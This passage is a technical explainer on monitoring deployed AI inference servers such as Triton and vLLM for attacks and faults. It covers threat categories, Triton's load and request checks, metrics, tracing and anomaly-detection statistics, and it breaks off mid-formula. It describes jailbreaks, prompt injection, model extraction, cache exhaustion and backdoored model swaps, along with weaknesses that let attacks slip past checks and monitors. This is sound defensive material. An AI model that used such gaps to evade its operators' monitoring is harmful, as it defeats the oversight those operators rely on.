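# Monitoring Deployed AI Models for Security Threats: Inference Servers, Anomaly Detection and Stability Testing

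## What does an inference server do, and what can go wrong while it runs?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the function fits a set of example data. Inference means running the trained model on a new input to get a prediction, such as the likelihood that a card payment is fraudulent or the next word of a sentence. It continues for as long as anybody uses the model, usually with the parameters unchanged.

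An inference server is software that loads trained models and uses them to answer requests. Every request, output, delay and error passes through it, so it is an obvious place to look for signs of an attack or a change in a model's behavior. But it is only one program in a longer chain, and some attacks leave their first traces elsewhere.

Operators can choose from several inference servers. Triton is NVIDIA's open-source server for models of nearly any kind, from image classifiers to decision trees, and is unrelated to the GPU programming language of the same name. NVIDIA now brands it Dynamo-Triton, which is easy to confuse with Dynamo, a separate NVIDIA product that spreads language models over many machines. vLLM, which originated at the University of California, Berkeley, according to PyTorch's *vLLM* page, is an open-source server specialised in large language models. NVIDIA lists it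 among the components that can run inside Triton. SGLang serves both language models and multimodal models, which take in images as well as text.

### The path of a request

When a shop's payment system asks a fraud model about a card purchase, the request first reaches a gateway, a separate program between the outside network and the server. The gateway authenticates the client, which means checking a key or certificate to confirm who is asking. It also decrypts the connection and rejects requests that are too large or too frequent. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines* for Dynamo assign all these tasks to the gateway. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* for Triton describe the same arrangement, in which Triton receives "only trusted, validated requests".

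The gateway records which customer sent each request, and the server records what the model did with it. To find out whether one customer has been sending thousands of odd queries, an operator has to join the two sets of records, which is possible only if both include the same request identifier.

After the gateway, the request goes to a scheduler in the server. In Triton, each model has its own scheduler, according to NVIDIA's *Triton Architecture*. The request waits in a queue until the scheduler picks it up, and the scheduler may combine it with other waiting requests into a batch. Batching saves time because a GPU, the graphics chip that most large models run on, performs many identical calculations at once, so it processes a group of inputs far faster together than one after another. But batching also makes the delay on any one request depend partly on what other people are sending.

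The scheduler hands the batch to a backend, the component that runs a given kind of model. Triton, for example, has one backend for PyTorch networks and another for the tree models common in fraud scoring. The server has already loaded the model and its configuration from a file store called the model repository. The backend runs the calculation, on the GPU if the model uses one, and returns the outputs. The server matches each output to its request and sends the shop its fraud score through the gateway.

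Not all operators divide tasks among components in the same way. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes a Microsoft service in which a load balancer between the gateway and the server batches requests and caps how much work may be pending. Anyone reading a latency chart therefore needs to know which component's queue it measures.

### What changes with a language model

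A language model runs once for every token (a short piece of text) it produces, whereas a fraud model runs once per request. Most of what is unusual about serving language models follows from this difference.

Those pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with a number. The server converts the prompt into tokens and passes them through the model, which produces logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The server turns the logits into probabilities and draws one token, a step known as sampling. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature, the usual formula is

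*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at a temperature of zero, servers always choose that token. The server adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. According to Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, which describes vLLM's code as of August 2025, this loop stops when the model produces an end marker, the output matches a stop phrase set by the client, or the text reaches a length limit.

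Each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing intermediate results at every step, the server stores two lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, in the KV cache. A request has two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt and fills the cache, then decode generates one token at a time, reading the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache. Operators time the phases separately. Time to first token covers the queue and prefill, and inter-token latency is the time between consecutive output tokens.

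The cache is large. vLLM allocates it in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and for a standard model Gordic gives the size of a block in one layer as

2 × 16 × (key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number),

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel units within the layer. Take a model with 32 layers, eight such heads of size 128, and two bytes per number. One block then occupies 64 kibibytes per layer and 2 mebibytes over all layers, or 128 kibibytes per token. A request of 64K (65,536) tokens would fill 8 gibibytes. That is close to a figure for a real model: *Vesta* (2026) puts a request of 64K tokens at 10 GB on a model named Hy3. With many requests in progress the cache becomes the main consumer of GPU memory, as *LLMRunner* (2026) notes.

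All the requests running on a GPU share one cache. *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) expresses the limit in tokens. If request *i* has a prompt of *P*ᵢ tokens and has generated *g*ᵢ so far, the sum of *P*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ over all running requests cannot exceed a fixed capacity *M*. If *M* is 100,000, a GPU can hold fifty requests of 2,000 tokens each, and one request of 60,000 tokens takes up as much space as thirty of them. When vLLM runs out of cache blocks, it leaves new requests waiting or evicts a low-priority one, whose cache it later has to rebuild.

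Requests finish at different times, so vLLM and SGLang use continuous batching, which selects the requests to run again after every step. A new request can join as soon as there is room, so requests from different users may share a GPU for only a few steps. The server keeps their texts separate, so each request's calculation uses only its own tokens. But the requests still affect each other's timing, and inter-token latency rises for all of them when the GPU is busy.

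### Six kinds of trouble

Most problems that can occur while a server runs fall into six categories. The right-hand column below matters most for monitoring, because an operator who watches the wrong place will see nothing unusual.

| Trouble | What it changes | Where it first becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs | The answer to a particular request; model and software stay as they were | The content of the request or of the answer |
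| Model extraction | Nothing on the server; an outsider gains a copy of the model's abilities | The pattern of queries from one account over time, or from several accounts together |
| Resource exhaustion | Speed and availability for everyone on the same hardware | Queue length, memory use, delays and refused requests |
| Exploitation of the server software | What the machine does, since the attacker's code runs with the server's permissions | Operating-system and network records: new processes, outgoing connections, changed files |
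| An altered or substituted model | All answers, or only the answers to inputs of the attacker's choosing | File and configuration records; failing that, the answers to test requests |
| Ordinary faults that resemble attacks | Delays, error rates or the answers themselves | The same places as the attacks, most often error codes and delays |

An attacker needs only permission to send requests to use hostile inputs. Against a classifier, the input may be an adversarial example, which is an image or transaction with small changes that make the model misclassify it. Against a language model, it may be a jailbreak (a prompt that draws out material the developer trained the model to refuse) or a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in a document that the model processes for someone else). The server handles these requests normally and reports success, so its latency and error charts can show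 nothing unusual during an attack.

Extraction is harder to see in a single request, because each query can be innocent. The attacker collects answers in bulk and trains another model on them, which is called distillation when the target is a language model. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, argues that one request reveals almost nothing about intent and that the signal is in a user's session: how regular the timing is, how refusals accumulate and how the content of the prompts drifts. Lee considers totals over an account's whole life too coarse because they hide when the behaviour changed. The argument is a reason to look at sessions, but it doesn't show that real extraction is visible in them, because Lee used synthetic sessions from an imaginary provider. Lee also concedes that a genuine researcher can resemble a distillation attacker.

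Resource exhaustion attacks exploit the shared cache. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) considers an attacker who is an ordinary paying tenant and sends long requests at the same time to fill the cache and slow down other people's requests. Unlike extraction, this is visible within minutes on any chart of memory and queues, but operators can't tell from the chart whether the cause is an attack or a customer who has just launched a popular product.

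The security risk in the server software itself comes largely from what it loads. NVIDIA advises operators to treat models, tokenisers and prompt templates as code that runs with the server's privileges. By default, Triton reads its model repository only once, at start-up, and NVIDIA warns that allowing changes during operation can let an attacker run arbitrary code. Malware inside the server can degrade the service or steal access keys and users' text, according to *LLM in the Middle* (2025). Text can also leak from the internal traffic of a large deployment. Some engines broadcast events about their KV caches to help route requests, and NVIDIA cautions that these events can contain token numbers, which anyone with the matching tokeniser can turn back into parts of the prompt. All of this can happen without affecting the model's answers. An attacker who controls the server also controls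 the metrics it publishes, which is why the table points to records from outside the server.

An attacker with write access to the repository can also swap the model. A crude swap changes many answers, while a model with a backdoor gives different answers only to inputs that contain a secret trigger, which may never appear in ordinary traffic. Comparing the files with an approved copy detects both kinds of swap, provided the approved copy was sound. If someone poisoned the training data, the approved copy is itself compromised and the files still match. According to Lee, no control at serving time can address such flaws.

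The last row of the table causes much of the practical difficulty. Two of the cases in Ranganathan and colleagues' study of Microsoft's service could easily have been mistaken for attacks. In one, a burst of traffic with unusually demanding sampling settings saturated the system and caused timeouts and refusals, much as a deliberate resource-exhaustion attack would. In the other, speech models under load occasionally returned malformed output, which an operator might have blamed on tampering. During the same incident, some long requests timed out at the front end although the machines behind it completed them, so the two sets of logs conflicted. Software bugs add to the confusion. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) summarises Liu and colleagues' catalogue of bugs in five inference engines, in which a good part of the problems appeared as wrong outputs or hangs rather than crashes.

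The headings overlap. An intruder who exploits the server may go on to replace the model, and a hurried extraction campaign can exhaust resources as a side effect. A failure can also start in one layer of a system and become visible in another, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper's layers run from data preparation through inference and hardware to the application that uses the answers. A system can stay available and return valid-looking responses while the quality of its answers falls, so "first visible" in the table applies only if someone is already collecting the right records.

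### The server as the thing watched and as the host of the watcher

An inference server can play two parts in all this, and product literature tends to run them together.

In the first, the operator's other tools monitor the server by collecting the measurements it publishes about its own operation, such as GPU use, throughput and latency. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic arrangement, in which a monitor captures a model's inputs and predictions and calculates metrics from them to find departures from expected behaviour. The monitor may run on a different machine.

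In the second case, the server hosts the anomaly detector, a program that scores how far an observation is from normal behaviour. The detector is often a trained model itself, and Triton can serve it like any other model. AMD's *What is Triton Inference Server?* describes hosting many different models on one shared cluster and chaining them together. A fixed chain of this kind is called an ensemble in Triton. A bank could use one to send each transaction through a detector and then the fraud model.

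NVIDIA's Triton reports metrics on its own performance and can run an anomaly detector that someone else has trained, but it does not detect anomalies itself. Readers could misunderstand this because NVIDIA lists model pipelines and performance metrics side by side among Triton's major features. Many of the detectors that people run on Triton look for faulty machine parts or intruders on an office network, which has nothing to do with the security of AI models. When a vendor advertises "anomaly detection with Triton", the buyer should ask what data the detector examines.

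The detector can also run on the same server whose traffic it examines. This is convenient because the inputs are already there and the detector can block a request before the model answers it. But an attacker who overloads the GPU slows the detector along with the model, and one who takes over the server can switch the detector off.

Two numbers describe how well a detector separates attacks from everything else. The true-positive rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm, so a detector that flags 18 of 20 attacks has a rate of 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless observations that raise an alarm, so a detector that flags 100 of 10,000 harmless requests has a rate of 1%. Anyone reporting either rate also has to specify what counts as one observation, because the same percentage means something different for a detector that scores single requests than for one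 that scores whole sessions.

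## What can Triton check about a model while serving it?

Triton's built-in checks test simple conditions, such as whether a model's files fit its configuration and whether a request has the right format. Some run once, when the server loads a model, and others run on every request. A well-prepared attack can pass all of them, but they still help security by limiting what an outsider can send. Triton also keeps counts and timings, which many of the detectors that operators add later use.

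### While the model loads

Each model in the repository needs a configuration. According to NVIDIA's *Model Configuration*, it must at least identify the platform or backend, the largest batch the model supports, and every input and output. Inputs and outputs are tensors, blocks of numbers or strings arranged along one or more dimensions. The configuration gives each tensor a name, a data type and a shape. For example, a fraud model might take a tensor of 16 floating-point numbers called "transaction" and return a tensor with a single number called "score".

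These declarations mostly catch accidental errors, such as a new version of the fraud model that expects 17 numbers when the configuration still specifies 16. How early an error is detected depends on the file format. Files in PyTorch's TorchScript format contain too little information about their inputs and outputs, so Triton relies on naming conventions or on the order in which the configuration lists the tensors. A mismatch in these files may go undetected until a request fails.

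By default, Triton fills in missing parts of the configuration, and for most TensorRT, ONNX and OpenVINO models it can derive all the required settings from the model file. This weakens the check, since a configuration derived from a file will always fit that file. If an intruder swapped in a model with different inputs, it would still load, and the first sign of trouble would be failed client requests. NVIDIA recommends turning the feature off where it isn't needed. An operator can also retrieve the running server's configuration and compare it with an approved copy. This is most useful when several machines share one repository, because Triton can use a different configuration file on each.

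The configuration also determines which version of a model Triton serves. Versions sit in numbered folders, and by default Triton serves only the one with the highest number. An attacker with write access to the repository could therefore add a folder numbered 999, and Triton would serve its contents after the next restart, or sooner if the operator has set the server to poll the repository for changes. A policy that lists the permitted version numbers prevents this, but the attacker can still overwrite the model file inside a permitted folder.

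An operator needs checksums to protect the contents of a model's files. A checksum is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. According to the Triton Inference Server project's README, Triton supports plug-ins called repository agents, which run when the server loads or unloads a model. The project's *Checksum Repository Agent* describes one that compares a model's files with checksums listed in the model's configuration.

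I would not rely on this agent against a determined intruder.

Triton's checksum agent supports only MD5, for which researchers can construct two different files with the same checksum. A malicious supplier could prepare a harmless and a harmful model with the same checksum, get the harmless one approved, and then replace it with the harmful one. A bigger problem is that the checksums are stored in the model's configuration, which is usually in the same repository as the model, so anyone who can change the model can probably change the checksum too. The agent will catch a corrupted download or an accidental overwrite, but to catch an intruder, the operator has to keep the approved checksums somewhere the intruder can't change them.

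Once the files have loaded, Triton can send a few warmup requests to each running copy of the model, and it does not report the model as ready until they are complete. Warmup is meant to prevent slow early answers rather than to test the model, because some backends postpone part of their preparation until the first request.

The only condition NVIDIA states for Triton's warmup is that the requests complete successfully. Warmup does not compare the outputs with expected values. Triton Inference Server's *Model Warmup* lists settings for the batch size, the inputs and the number of repetitions, but none for a correct answer. The inputs can be zeros, random numbers or data from a file, according to the Triton Inference Server reference on input types. A fraud model that gave every transaction a score of 0.5 would pass, as would a substitute model with the same input and output formats. An operator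 who wants to check the answers has to send golden requests, which are fixed test requests with known acceptable answers.

The last loading check is readiness. Other software can query an address on Triton to find out whether to send it traffic. Under the default setting, called strict readiness, Triton reports that it is ready only when all the selected models have loaded. Another default makes the server exit if there is an error during start-up. However, Triton can report that it is ready even if it has loaded the wrong model.

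### When a request arrives

Triton compares the tensors in each request with the model's configuration. If the configured shape of an input is [4, −1], the second dimension can have any size. If it is [4, 4], Triton accepts only that exact shape, even if the model could handle others. Operators can use this as a simple security control. A model that accepts images of any size may need only one size in practice, and declaring that size makes Triton reject enormous images that outsiders send to use up memory.

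A tensor can have the right type and shape and still contain nonsense. The fraud model's 16 numbers might include a negative purchase amount or a customer aged 4,000. Checking type and shape is even less useful for a language model, because a prompt usually arrives as a string and a jailbreak passes the check just as an ordinary request does. Operators have to write their own validation for the values. NVIDIA advises them to treat the values in a request as untrusted even when the caller has logged in, and to validate them against an explicit policy before using them to open files, contact other machines or decode media.

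A valid request then waits in a queue. A model's batching settings let an operator cap the number of waiting requests and set a timeout after which Triton rejects a request or moves it behind others. Both limits are off by default. During an overload, delays keep growing unless these limits are set, in which case delays level off and more requests fail.

Triton also has a rate limiter, which controls how models on the same machine share resources. An operator can give each copy of a model a priority, and a copy with priority 2 gets half as many chances to run as one with priority 1. The rate limiter works the same way no matter who sent the request, so limits on individual customers still belong in the gateway.

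A model that streams its output, as many language models do, may send many responses to a single request. Triton stores these responses in objects that it keeps in memory for reuse, so the number of objects also needs a limit. The default is the largest integer the setting can hold, which is effectively no limit. NVIDIA warns operators who stream to untrusted clients to set a lower one.

### What the metrics can reveal

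Triton records counts and timings while it handles requests. It uses the format of Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system that collects numbers from other programs at regular intervals. According to NVIDIA's *Metrics*, Triton makes these numbers available as plain text but does not send them anywhere. If nobody collects them, there is no history to consult after an incident.

| Metric | What it measures | What a change may mean |
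|---|---|---|
| Successful requests | Requests that completed without an error | A surge in traffic, or clients that can no longer reach the server |
| Failed requests | Failures by reason: REJECTED (timed out in the queue), CANCELED, BACKEND (an error while the model ran) and OTHER | Many REJECTED failures suggest overload; many BACKEND failures suggest a faulty model or inputs that break it |
| Pending requests | Requests waiting to run at this moment | If the number keeps growing, requests are arriving faster than the model can process them |
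| Queue time | Total time that requests have spent waiting | Overload, hostile or otherwise |
| Compute time | Total time spent running the model, with separate totals for preparing inputs and outputs | Heavier inputs, slower hardware or a different model |
| Response-cache hits and misses | How often Triton found a stored answer to an identical request | A change in how often clients repeat themselves |
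| GPU memory in use | Bytes occupied on each GPU | Memory pressure, or another program on the same GPU |

Most of these are counters, which are running totals that only go up until the server restarts. Pending requests and GPU memory are gauges, which give the current value. Counters can reveal short attacks that gauges miss. If a burst of requests begins and ends between two readings, the gauge for pending requests may look normal both times, but the queue-time counter will still include the extra waiting. A counter that unexpectedly falls to zero usually means the server has restarted, and under Triton's default settings, changed model files take effect at a restart.

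Triton labels its request metrics with the model's name and version but not the client's identity, which is the biggest gap for security. Without the gateway's records, an operator can't tell one customer who sends 10,000 queries to copy a model from 10,000 customers who send one each.

Request counts can also understate how much an outsider is extracting. Triton counts a request with eight inputs as one successful request but eight inferences, so someone collecting answers in bulk could send 64 inputs at a time and barely affect the request rate. The inference count would show the increase, but it excludes answers from the response cache.

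That cache stores complete answers, and when an identical request arrives, Triton can return the stored answer without running the model. An operator who tests a live model by repeating the same request may therefore be checking only the cache. The response cache is separate from the KV cache inside a language model, although NVIDIA's *AIPerf Server Metrics Reference* lists both in the same row of a table comparing servers.

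The same comparison lists no token counts or inter-token latency among Triton's general metrics, so operators of language models also need metrics from the backends. The backend for TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's engine for language models, can report input and output lengths, which would show a wave of unusually long prompts. vLLM reports the share of its KV cache in use. According to NVIDIA's reference, a cache more than 90% full is nearly full, and any eviction of a running request is a sign of memory pressure. These figures are more useful than total GPU memory use, which hardly changes after vLLM reserves a large part of the memory at start-up.

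### Reading the counters: an example

Suppose an operator reads one model's counters twice, 60 seconds apart. The second reading shows 6,000 more successes, 30 more failures and 90,000,000 more microseconds of queue time. Then:

- Throughput is 6,000 / 60 = 100 successes per second.
- The failure share is 30 / (6,000 + 30), or about 0.5%.
- Mean queue time is 90,000,000 / 6,000 = 15,000 microseconds, or 15 milliseconds.

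An operator can check the queue time against the number of pending requests. For example, if requests accumulate 90 seconds of waiting over 60 seconds, an average of about 1.5 requests were waiting at any moment. If the pending count is usually around 40, the operator has probably misread something.

If 6,000 requests have a mean queue time of 15 milliseconds, each may have waited about 15 milliseconds, or 60 may have waited a full second while the other 5,940 waited about 5 milliseconds. In the second case, 1% of customers would have had a noticeably worse time. Triton can publish quantiles, such as the queue time that 99% of requests do not exceed, but operators have to turn these on, and NVIDIA still describes them as experimental. For models that stream their responses, Triton also offers an optional histogram of the time to the first response. NVIDIA's sample output for that histogram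 covers 37 requests. Their mean was 291 milliseconds, but one took between two and five seconds.

The reasons for the 30 failures matter too. If they are all REJECTED, the model is probably overloaded. If they are all BACKEND and began just after a deployment, the new version is the likely cause. A run of BACKEND failures without a deployment might come from someone experimenting with inputs that crash the model, or from a bug in a customer's software.

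Triton counts some failures in ensembles twice. In NVIDIA's example, one model inside an ensemble times out in the queue. Triton records one REJECTED failure for that model and two OTHER failures for the ensemble, one for the model and one for the client's original request. If the 30 failures in the earlier example came from an ensemble and all happened this way, only 15 client requests failed, or about 0.25%. The operator has to check the individual models' metrics to find the reason.

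### Following a single request

Unlike metrics, which summarize traffic, a trace records one request's progress through the server. According to NVIDIA's *Triton Server Trace*, tracing is off by default, and once an operator turns it on, Triton traces every thousandth request unless the operator sets a different rate.

A trace can contain two kinds of detail. The TIMESTAMPS level records when the request reached each stage, which helps an operator tell whether a queue, a large input or the model itself caused a slow answer. In one of NVIDIA's samples, a request took 404 microseconds, including 18 in the queue and 244 running the model. The TENSORS level records the inputs and outputs. For an ensemble, it can also show what each model passed to the next, so an investigator can see which step first produced a strange value.

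TENSORS is the only one of these built-in records that includes the client's input and the model's output. This makes it useful after an attack, but it also means the record stores customers' private data. For this reason, NVIDIA recommends leaving tracing off unless it is required.

Sampling limits which attacks show up in traces. At 100 requests a second, tracing one request in a thousand produces one trace every ten seconds. If somebody copied a model using 10,000 queries, about ten of them would be traced, but a single jailbreak would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being traced. Tracing every request solves this but takes a lot of storage.

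A more selective method uses OpenTelemetry, a common standard for passing traces between programs. If a client or gateway attaches an OpenTelemetry identifier to a request, Triton traces that request whatever the sampling rate, according to NVIDIA's Triton documentation. With the rate set to zero, Triton traces only those requests, so a gateway could attach identifiers just to the traffic of a few suspicious accounts. It would also need to remove identifiers that arrive from outside, because otherwise any client could force the server to produce traces. The main drawback is that OpenTelemetry mode does not support the TENSORS level, so the operator gets timings but no content.

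Timestamps in Triton's own traces may count from the machine's last reboot, while OpenTelemetry traces use the ordinary time of day. Investigators should therefore match Triton's own traces to a gateway log by the shared request identifier, not by timestamp.

### Adding a check of the model's behaviour

The checks described so far can show that a request is well formed and that the server is healthy, but not that the answer is right or that the caller is honest. To get evidence about either, the operator has to add other checks, which Triton supports.

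Consider a classifier that sorts images into three classes and returns a probability for each. One simple check is to measure how undecided the model is, using entropy:

*H*(*p*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of class *i*, and a class with probability zero adds nothing. The result, in bits, is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one class. It is highest when all classes are equally likely, which for three classes gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585.

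A confident output such as (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of about 0.16 bits. An uncertain one such as (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has about 1.56 bits, close to the maximum. With an illustrative threshold of 1.2 bits, the check would flag only the second output. A real threshold should come from a record of the model's normal outputs.

An operator could add this check to Triton as follows:

1. Write a small Python program for Triton's Python backend. The program has to define a class named TritonPythonModel, as the Triton Inference Server project's README explains, and Triton then serves it like any other model.
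2. Create an ensemble in which the classifier is one step and the Python program is the next. NVIDIA's *Ensemble Models* shows how each step maps its inputs and outputs to shared names. If the classifier's output has the shared name "class_probabilities", the checking step can take "class_probabilities" as its input.
3. In the Python program, calculate the entropy, compare it with the threshold, and return a flag. If the classifier returns logits, convert them to probabilities first.
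4. Register a custom metric and add one to it whenever the program raises a flag.

NVIDIA's *Custom Metrics Example* demonstrates the last step with a Python model that counts its own processing time. The new metric appears alongside Triton's standard ones, labelled with the model's name and version, so the operator's existing Prometheus system can collect it without extra work. It would be worthwhile to add a second counter for the sum of all entropies. If that sum rises by 1,200 bits over 6,000 requests, the mean is 0.2 bits per request. A gradual increase in the mean over several weeks may be noticeable long before many individual outputs cross the threshold.

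An ensemble's steps are fixed, so an operator who wants to handle flagged images differently, such as by sending them to a slower and more accurate model, needs a Python program that calls the other models. NVIDIA's *Business Logic Scripting* describes this method, which allows conditions and loops. But Triton does not trace models called this way unless the program passes the trace to them.

The entropy check has a serious weakness as a security measure because entropy depends only on the set of probabilities, not on which class each belongs to. If an attacker alters an image so that the model's output changes from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the answer is now wrong, but the entropy is the same. The check would miss this mistake and would flag many blurred but unaltered photographs. It is better suited to detecting a change in the images as a whole than to catching a careful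 attacker.

It also adds a point of failure, because the whole ensemble request fails if the checking step crashes, even when the classifier has produced an answer. Like other code in the model repository, the checking program may run with the server's privileges, so operators should review it as carefully as the model it checks.

A Python step before the fraud model could also check inputs, rejecting negative purchase amounts and impossible ages that Triton's type and shape checks allow through. For a language model, the entropy check takes more work, because the operator has to get the probabilities for every token from the backend and decide how to combine them. Averaging over a long answer could hide a few very uncertain words.

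### MLServer and TensorFlow Serving

Other general-purpose servers divide the work similarly. MLServer, an open-source server from the company Seldon, is written in Python and also supports custom metrics. Its main advantage here is a ready-made component that runs detectors from Alibi Detect, Seldon's library for finding outliers and drift. An operator still has to choose a detector and fit it to normal data, but writes less code than with Triton.

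TensorFlow Serving is built mainly for TensorFlow models. The model file includes a signature that gives the names and types of the inputs and outputs. The server can replay recorded requests to warm up a new version, and it can publish Prometheus metrics if the operator enables them. It has no equivalent of Triton's Python backend, so a check on the model's answers would normally run in a separate program. Unlike Triton, it regularly looks for new version folders by default and loads the one with the highest number, so a model added by an intruder can go into service without a restart.

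## How does an anomaly detector turn serving data into an alarm?

An anomaly detector compares what a server is doing now with a record of what it normally does, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. It works from data that the server and gateway already produce, such as failure counts, queue times, model outputs and the identity of each client. Turning those data into an alarm takes four steps:

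1. Choose the signals. The operator of a fraud model might pick the number of failed requests per minute, or the 16 numbers that describe each transaction.
2. Learn a baseline, which is a summary of how those signals behave during a period that the operator believes was normal.
3. Calculate an anomaly score for each new observation. The score measures how far the observation lies from the baseline.
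4. Apply a threshold. A score above it raises an alarm.

*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on language models that analyse logs, describes much the same sequence. The studies it covers divide a log into sessions or time windows, convert each one into a form a program can compare, and then score it.

The first step limits the others, because a detector that measures only latency can't detect a jailbreak. Window size also matters. A language model may run hundreds of times to produce one answer, and a pause of a second or two partway through barely changes a one-minute average.

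The second step is harder than it sounds because "normal" depends on circumstances. A language model takes longer over long texts, so any fixed limit on latency will either produce false alarms for long requests or miss slowdowns in short ones. Du, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *LatencyPrism*, describe a system at Alibaba Cloud that gets around this by predicting how long each decoding step should take under the current load. The main input to the prediction is the batch size multiplied by the length of the text so far, which determines how much of the KV cache the GPU has to read. The anomaly score is the slowdown that load does not explain:

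*E* = max(0, (actual time − predicted time) / actual time)

If a step should take 20 milliseconds but takes 25, *E* is 0.2. The system averages *E* over ten steps and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a fixed cap or is more than three standard deviations above its mean in the training data.

When Du and colleagues deliberately introduced faults, this detector caught 99.9% of the abnormal cases with a false-positive rate of 0.59%. A fixed threshold of 15% caught 99.3% with no false positives, but it reacted more slowly. So the adaptive threshold did not clearly beat the fixed one in that test. The argument for the adaptive threshold is that 15% happened to suit those faults and that workload, and an operator can't know the right number for a new workload in advance.

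To choose a threshold, operators usually score a fresh set of normal observations and pick a value that only a small share of them, such as 1%, exceed. That share is the false-positive rate to expect on similar requests. Seldon warns in its detector documentation that a good threshold is often hard to find.

### One odd request, a lasting fault, or drift

A detector for a single odd request has only one chance to catch it. If somebody submits a transaction for an amount that no customer has ever spent, the detector has to recognise it from that transaction alone, since the next request may be ordinary.

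A detector has many chances to catch an abnormal state that persists. If a memory fault has corrupted the fraud model's parameters, every later transaction passes through the damaged model. By combining evidence from many requests, the detector can raise an alarm within a few seconds even if it misses most of the evidence in each one.

Drift can occur without any individual request looking strange. For example, a bank's customers make more purchases abroad in summer. Each purchase is of a familiar kind, but the mix has changed, so the operator has to compare a group of recent requests with a group of older ones to detect the drift. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that drift can start in more places in a language-model service, because the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, the tools it uses, and the policy on what it refuses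 can all change.

### Scoring a single observation

The simplest anomaly score is the z-score:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the new value, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the baseline. If queue time averages 15 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 4, a reading of 27 has a z-score of 3. In a normal distribution, about 0.3% of readings lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Serving delays have a long upper tail, so they usually cross that limit more often.

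Bad baseline data easily distorts the z-score. Suppose the baseline consists of nine one-minute counts of failures: 17, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 200, where an attack caused the last. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation is about 60. A later minute with 100 failures then has a z-score of 1, which looks ordinary.

The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) resist this. The MAD is the median distance of the readings from their median, and multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. In the example, the median is 20 and the MAD is 2, so the scaled MAD is about 3. The minute with 100 failures now has a score of about 27.

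Two signals can each be normal while their combination is not. Long prompts usually take longer to process, so a fairly long prompt with a fairly short processing time is odd even if neither value is. The Mahalanobis distance takes such relationships into account:

*D* = √((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**))

In this formula, **x** is the list of new values, **μ** is the list of their means, and **Σ** is the covariance matrix, which records how the signals vary together. Suppose prompt length and processing time have a correlation of 0.9. A request with both values 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of about 1.5. If prompt length is 1.5 standard deviations above average and processing time is 1.5 below, the distance is about 6.7. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance to combine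 anomaly scores from all the layers of a language model into one number.

When the relationships are too complicated for a covariance matrix, an operator can train an autoencoder. TensorFlow's *Intro to Autoencoders* defines it as a neural network trained to copy its input to its output. The usual design has a narrow middle layer with fewer numbers than the input, so the network can't simply pass everything through. According to *Chapter 19 Autoencoders*, this compression forces it to capture the most dominant features of the data. If it has trained on normal data, it should copy normal inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, often the mean squared difference between the input **x** and the copy **x̂**:

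*L* = (1/*d*) Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)²

where *d* is the number of values. Take a transaction with three values, (0.9, 0.1, 0.5). If the autoencoder's copy is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), the error is about 0.007. An unfamiliar transaction of (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) might come back as (0.8, 0.3, 0.4), with an error of about 0.15, more than twenty times as large. Most of that error comes from the second value, which gives an investigator somewhere to start.

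The main advantage of an autoencoder is that it needs no examples of attacks. But a network with too much capacity may also learn to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, and then the anomaly score can't distinguish them from normal ones.

### Testing for drift

A test for drift takes two samples, such as last month's requests and today's, and estimates whether both could have come from the same distribution. For a single number, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the old sample with values up to *x*, and *G*(*x*) the same for the new sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

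*D* = maxₓ |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

If 30% of last month's purchases and 42% of today's cost £20 or less, *D* is at least 0.12. For large samples of sizes *n* and *m*, *D* would exceed about 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*)/(*nm*)) by chance less than 5% of the time. With 1,000 purchases in each sample, that limit is 0.061, so 0.12 is good evidence of a change.

With 100,000 purchases in each sample, the limit falls to 0.006. The test will then detect changes far too small to affect the fraud model, such as the difference between a Tuesday and a Wednesday, so an operator with this much traffic should also set a minimum gap worth acting on. Testing many signals also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, an operator who tests 16 signals every hour can expect almost one false alarm an hour even if nothing has changed. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of signals, though repeated testing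 will still produce some false alarms over time.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't extend easily to prompts or images, which take hundreds of numbers to describe. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does. It relies on a kernel, a function *k*(*a*, *b*) that measures how similar two items are. A common kernel is exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖² / 2*s*²), which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by *s*. For old items *x* and *x*′ and new items *y* and *y*′, the squared discrepancy is

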